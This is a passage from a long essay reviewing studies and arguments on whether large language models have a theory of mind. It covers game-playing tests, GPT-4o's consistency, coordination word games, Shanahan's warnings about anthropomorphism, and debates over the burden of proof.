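| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 could predict that its partner would play rock again but played almost at random. A later model, Llama 3 70B, still lost 0.24 points per round when the prompt included its partner's next move.

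It is questionable how much this has to do with minds. The learning program predicts its partner's moves by counting past ones, without representing beliefs or desires. A player who knows that rock is coming and doesn't choose paper has failed to apply the rules of the game. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to reasoning over a long record of play. They also say that it makes no practical difference whether a model explicitly represents its partner's mind, so their test isn't meant to satisfy anyone who wants computation matching. But they do show that we can't tell from a high score on questions about a character how a model will treat a partner.

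The newest model tested, a small reasoning model from early 2025, reversed the gap by playing well but predicting badly. But it lost 0.91 points per round at rock, paper, scissors against a partner that used a tit-for-tat strategy, although it did very well against a similar partner in a game that rewards coordination.

### Does GPT-4o use one theory or several?

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, address the objection about process more directly. They argue that having a theory of mind means having a single causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. This causal model should be coherent, apply to different kinds of situation, and give predictions that agree with its explanations. It need not be the one people have, so a language model could pass while reasoning differently from people.

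Researchers described a room to GPT-4o in which a character called Jason was next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container held apples, oranges or both. They varied what the containers held, what Jason believed they held and which fruit he liked, which gave 243 combinations, and asked which container he would open. GPT-4o's answers agreed better with a program that took account of beliefs, desires and effort than with simpler programs that left out one or more of these. This is modest evidence of coherence, because always answering "box" would have been right in 85% of cases.

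They then moved the problem to a film festival, with one film starting in five minutes and another in 90. Action and romance films replaced apples and oranges, and waiting replaced walking. If GPT-4o had used one general theory in both settings, its answers should have matched closely. The correlation between settings was only 0.48 for predicted actions. When GPT-4o had to infer beliefs and desires from an action, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires.

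The fruit and film settings are less alike than Muchovej and colleagues assume. Someone who likes apples but not oranges can take just an apple from a box that holds both, whereas someone who likes action but not romance can't watch only the action in an action romance, and might sensibly wait for the other film. So part of the mismatch may reflect good judgement, and there are no human answers to compare.

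Their test of consistency avoids this problem because it stays within one setting. They used GPT-4o's own predictions to calculate what it ought to infer from each action. If it thinks an action is much more likely under one belief than another, seeing that action should lead it towards that belief. In a more lenient check, they gave GPT-4o the beliefs and desires it had inferred and tested whether it then predicted the action it had been explaining. On both measures, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement they expected. They conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, which is too strong, because the two did agree to some extent. Even so, this is the kind of evidence that Ullman's reply calls for, because a system with a separate rule for each question, like the mirror-test robot, would probably fail in this way.

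The results come from a single model in November 2024. Muchovej and colleagues expected other models to do no better but did not test any, so this evidence does not support extending the title's claim to the reasoning models that followed.

### Choosing the same word

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues at Google (2026) run a functional test on a much newer model. The test uses Schelling points, which are choices that people can settle on without communicating because each expects the other to find them obvious. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win only if they pick the same word. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

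The best choice depends on what each player knows about the other. If both players know each other's profession, they should pick "stitches", which suits both. If only the tailor knows who the partner is, both should pick "scalpel", because the surgeon can't know that fabric matters to the tailor. If neither knows, Rocca and colleagues expect "bicycle", which is unrelated to either profession. The prompts always state what each player knows about the other's knowledge. No object moves while someone is away, so a model cannot succeed by following the Sally–Anne plot.

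Each of 14 models played 90 games. When at least one player knew the other's profession, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time. When only one player knew, most of the other models chose it 20% to 30% of the time. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time. Usually, the player who knew more failed to account for what the other didn't know. When neither player knew anything, almost every model failed unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction.

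This test addresses two objections because it avoids the familiar plot and requires the model to act on what it infers. Rocca and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models wrote out, which gives some evidence of how they made their choices. In many failed games, that reasoning described both players' knowledge correctly, but the model still chose badly. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide because models can give convincing explanations that have little to do with how they reached an answer.

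Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead calls for some caution because the same model wrote the ten scenarios and judged the reasoning. Each model also played with a copy of itself, which presumably found the same words obvious. Rocca and colleagues plan to pair different models and to test people. Human scores matter most for the games between strangers. "Bicycle" stands out as the odd word, but "stitches" connects the other two, and two strangers might well settle on that.

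## When is it misleading to say that a model has a theory of mind?

These experiments are hard to describe without words for mental states. In the word game, one copy of a model "knows" its partner's profession and has to allow for what its partner "doesn't know". Critics worry that such words encourage anthropomorphism, the attribution of human mental qualities to something without sufficient grounds. Shanahan (2022) set out this worry in *Talking About Large Language Models*, two months before Kosinski's preprint appeared. He discusses belief, knowledge and reasoning in general, so applying his argument to theory of mind takes some work.

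### Shanahan's argument

Shanahan starts with what he calls the bare-bones model, which only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. If someone enters "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues with "Neil Armstrong", it has predicted which words are likely to come next in human writing. It does the same when it completes a sentence about Frodo Baggins returning to the Shire, although a reader knows that this sentence is about a novel and the first is about the real world. Shanahan concludes that knowing which word tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing which country is south of Rwanda.

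However, people usually use a model as part of a larger system, such as a chatbot, rather than on its own. The chatbot's software manages the turns of the conversation. In Shanahan's example, the software also adds hidden text introducing a conversation with a knowledgeable AI agent, so that a helpful answer is the most likely continuation. Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but he concludes that a simple chatbot does not.

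His reason is that describing something in mental words leads people to expect human abilities from it. Suppose Alice asks her friend Bob and a simple chatbot which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer "Burundi". If she says that Bob knows this, she can also expect that he understood who was asking and why, and that he could check a map and change his mind. The chatbot can do none of this. Saying that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed misleads nobody, because nobody expects a watch to learn from the mistake. But chatbots behave so much like people that users may take such words literally.

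Shanahan would let researchers keep using mental words, but he recommends that they regularly remind themselves how these systems work, distinguish the model from the system it is part of, and take particular care when they write papers or talk to policymakers and journalists. He accepts saying that a model "encodes" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) argue in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* that researchers need this reminder. They analysed hundreds of thousands of articles and found that anthropomorphic terms were becoming more common in work on language models.

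In a 2024 note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan explains that when he writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word is not always appropriate for them, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. He rejects some readers' interpretation that a chatbot is just a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. The word becomes more appropriate by degrees. A chatbot that only produces text cannot look in a pot to see whether it is full of water. Systems that take in images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot come progressively closer to the creatures we normally describe as having beliefs.

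With this clarification, Shanahan's paper does not show that a language model could never have a theory of mind. Whether the phrase is misleading depends on what it leads people to expect of a particular system. That changes as systems do. By his standard, an agent that searches the web and runs programs needs fewer caveats than the chatbots of 2022.

His point about checking the world matters less for false-belief stories than for geography, because the story contains everything needed for the answer. His remark about Alice matters more. He writes that a simple chatbot does not know that a person is asking, what she wants to find out or how the answer will affect her beliefs. In effect, he denies that it has a theory of mind about its user. Saying that a model has a theory of mind is therefore especially misleading when it leads people to expect a model that can answer questions about Sally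 to keep track of their own beliefs too.

Shanahan has also suggested describing a chatbot's conversation as role play, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes up this proposal. It lets people describe what a chatbot says in ordinary words without assuming that the chatbot means what it says. The role-play description helps more with a chatbot's statements about its own feelings than with theory of mind, because a model needs to predict people correctly to play a perceptive character well.

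### Two descriptions of one pass

Kosinski collected 1,000 continuations from GPT-4 of the story about Sam and the mislabelled bag of popcorn. In essentially all of them, Sam told her friend that she had found chocolate. This result can be described in mental terms, by saying that GPT-4 worked out that Sam had been misled and attributed a false belief to her, or in terms of text prediction, by saying that it gave "chocolate" nearly all of the probability after that story.

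GPT-4 was predicting the next token, but that would also have been true if it had answered "popcorn". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) raises this as one of its objections to dismissing models as next-token predictors. The label fits any answer, so it gives no reason to expect one answer over another, whereas crediting a model with theory of mind gives a reason to expect it to succeed at other tasks that require the ability. The paper adds that a model may both predict tokens and have a theory of mind, just as an account of someone's neurons doesn't rule out explaining her actions by her beliefs.

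A description of a model can avoid mental terms and still be more informative than "it predicts the next token." For example, Ullman suggested that GPT-3.5 had learned the usual plot of the test stories, and we can use that description to predict how the model will handle new cases.

| New case | Expected if the model works out beliefs | Expected if it learned the usual plot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
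| Someone Sam trusts has told her the bag holds popcorn | popcorn | chocolate | GPT-3.5 favoured chocolate; GPT-4 favoured popcorn in a similar story |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat to the box | box | basket | GPT-3.5 favoured the basket |
| The character looks at a transparent container with a false label | true contents | what the label says | GPT-4 named the true contents 40% of the time |
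| Two players must pick the same word without communicating | choice depends on what each player knows | no particular expectation | Gemini 3.1 Pro usually succeeded when at least one knew the other's profession; most models did not |

GPT-3.5's errors are what we would expect if it were repeating a learned plot. That description understates what GPT-4 can do, but saying that GPT-4 has a theory of mind would overstate it. It would be more informative to say that GPT-4 can usually use information in a story about what a character knows.

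Even the bare next-token description can be more informative than Grzankowski and colleagues allow. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her December 2025 NeurIPS keynote. Researchers found that GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was unlikely text than when an equivalent task had a more likely answer. Someone who thought only about how developers train such models could have predicted this.

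Games against an opponent are less like the familiar stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk. A computer program chose whether to inspect, adapting to what the player seemed to expect of it. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. In a version of rock, paper, scissors, it adjusted to increasingly sophisticated opponents and did better than people.

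These results support describing GPT-5 in mental terms, since having learned a story about marbles would not help it in either game. But a higher score does not always mean better predictions. When the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash predict the inspector's choice before each move, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were right less often than chance.

### The wider dispute about understanding

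People also disagree about whether language models understand anything. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe two camps. One holds that the models truly understand language, though not yet as well as people, citing their performance and how much they improve with size. The other holds that they have learned the form of language without its meaning because they have no experience of the world, as when a model uses the word "tickle" without ever having been tickled.

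In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language processing, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. The question concerned language and what is possible in principle, so we can't infer from the result how many researchers would have credited any existing model with theory of mind. The example of the tickle doesn't carry over easily to theory of mind either, because it concerns a bodily sensation, and nobody needs a particular sensation to work out where Sally thinks her marble is.

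Mitchell and Krakauer include theory-of-mind tests among those that may be reliable for people but unreliable for models. They describe a reading test on which BERT came close to human performance by relying on words such as "not" that happened to correlate with the right answer. When researchers removed these correlations, BERT did no better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer also suggest that for very large models, any test might contain statistical patterns that allow a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding. On its own, this would make every pass worthless as evidence, so they call for methods that show how a model reaches its answers.

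They propose that there may be several modes of understanding. People build compact models of cause and effect from little data, while language models draw on statistical patterns across enormous amounts of text, and each approach may suit different problems. If a model used such patterns to predict people's behaviour reliably, it would be odd to call the patterns "spurious". Whether the model then had theory of mind would depend on whether the term requires it to use the same kind of computation as people. Either way, people would need to know where its predictions stop being reliable.

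### Reasons to use mental words anyway

Daniel Dennett defended a more permissive view. He said we can predict what something will do from its physical make-up, from its design, or by taking what he called the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On his account, attributing beliefs is justified when it helps us predict behaviour. Martians clever enough to reach Earth, he wrote, would have beliefs in this sense whatever was inside them. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* applies this view to language models and argues that knowing about graphics cards and network layers is little help to someone trying to get a useful answer from a model.

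One commenter on that essay replied that we also say a thermostat "wants" to keep a room warm, without expecting it to make plans. We expect different things of thermostats and people, and don't yet know which of these expectations suit language models. Shanahan could agree, since he accepts the intentional stance as a shorthand and objects only when people bring expectations that the system cannot meet.

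Kosinski draws on Dennett and Alan Turing to argue that behaviour is the only evidence we have about any mind, including other people's. He also answers John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese replies by following instructions. Searle concluded that a computer doing the same would not understand Chinese. Kosinski agrees that the person in the room doesn't understand it, but compares that person to a single neuron. He argues that if we replaced every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room that did the same job, the whole system would still understand Chinese. He concludes that theory of mind must appear somewhere between a single neuron and a complete copy of a brain, and leaves readers to decide whether current models have reached that point.

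This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine cannot have theory of mind because none of its parts do, but it gives no reason to think that GPT-4 has theory of mind. Kosinski also says that the difference between having the ability and behaving as if one had it is "largely meaningless in practical terms". That is true only if the behaviour stays the same in new situations, and GPT-4's answers about transparent containers show that it may not.

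Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise people who dismiss models as "just" something simple. They argue that calling a model just a next-token predictor is like calling people "next-child producers", since evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants. A simple objective can produce a complicated system. They add that developers now also train models on people's ratings and on rewards for correct answers. Shanahan had argued that training on ratings only slightly skews a model of human text, but this is harder to maintain for reasoning models, whose developers reward correct answers whether or not a person would have been likely to write them.

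Others say that a model is just a machine and that only humans can think. Hussain and colleagues reply that if this is a definition, it is unhelpful, because researchers learned a great deal by extending words such as "emotion" to animals. They warn against anthropocentrism, the tendency to regard human abilities as too special for anything else to have. They ask critics to name the ability that models lack and to hold people to the same standard. Their complaint does not apply to Ullman, who named an ability and tested for it, and they explicitly exempt research on particular failures.

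In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers often explain away a model's successes but take its failures at face value, a mistake Ullman's readers can also make. They also reject the assumption that a method must be inferior because people don't use it. They still require the model's method to work on new problems, but it could be quite unlike ours.

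### Who has to prove what

Ullman would begin with a strong presumption that language models lack theory of mind, because people readily see faces in clouds and purposes in the wind. Kosinski replies that no number of failures can prove that a model lacks it. He is right, but failures can still make the ability very unlikely. For example, several smaller models solved none of his 40 tasks. If those tasks are a fair sample of their kind, a model with that record probably couldn't solve more than about 7% of such tasks.

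Comparative psychologists have a similar presumption about animals. In 1894, C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one would do. Pang and colleagues invoke this rule, now called Morgan's Canon, in their letter to Kosinski. The rule can be very hard to satisfy. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) describes an unresolved debate over whether most evidence that animals attribute beliefs could be explained by their responding to regularities in each other's behaviour.

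Millière and Rathkopf quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's reply to such worries: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". Grzankowski and colleagues argue that simplicity should decide only between explanations that are otherwise equally good. It can also be unclear which explanation is simpler. "Always repeat the label" is simpler than theory of mind, but each exception a critic adds to fit GPT-4's answers makes it less extravagant to suppose that the model represents what Sam knows.

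In her keynote, Mitchell favours Sober's approach. She tells the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions. This explanation was simpler, but Pfungst established it with experiments that could have disproved it.

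In her principles for evaluating models, also published in *AI Magazine* in 2026, Mitchell recommends that researchers test rival explanations, vary the problems, study the errors and check whether a model failed for an unrelated reason. Her group's work on visual puzzles shows why both successes and failures need checking. When reasoning models correctly answered puzzles presented as text, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. When the same puzzles were presented as images, the models sometimes stated the right rule but couldn't apply it, for instance because they misjudged the size of the grid.

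Psychologists treat claims about infants with the same suspicion. In 2007, researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another climb a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later, a second group argued that the babies simply liked seeing the climber bounce, which it did only after being helped. The first group's lead author answered with new experiments, and in 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper.
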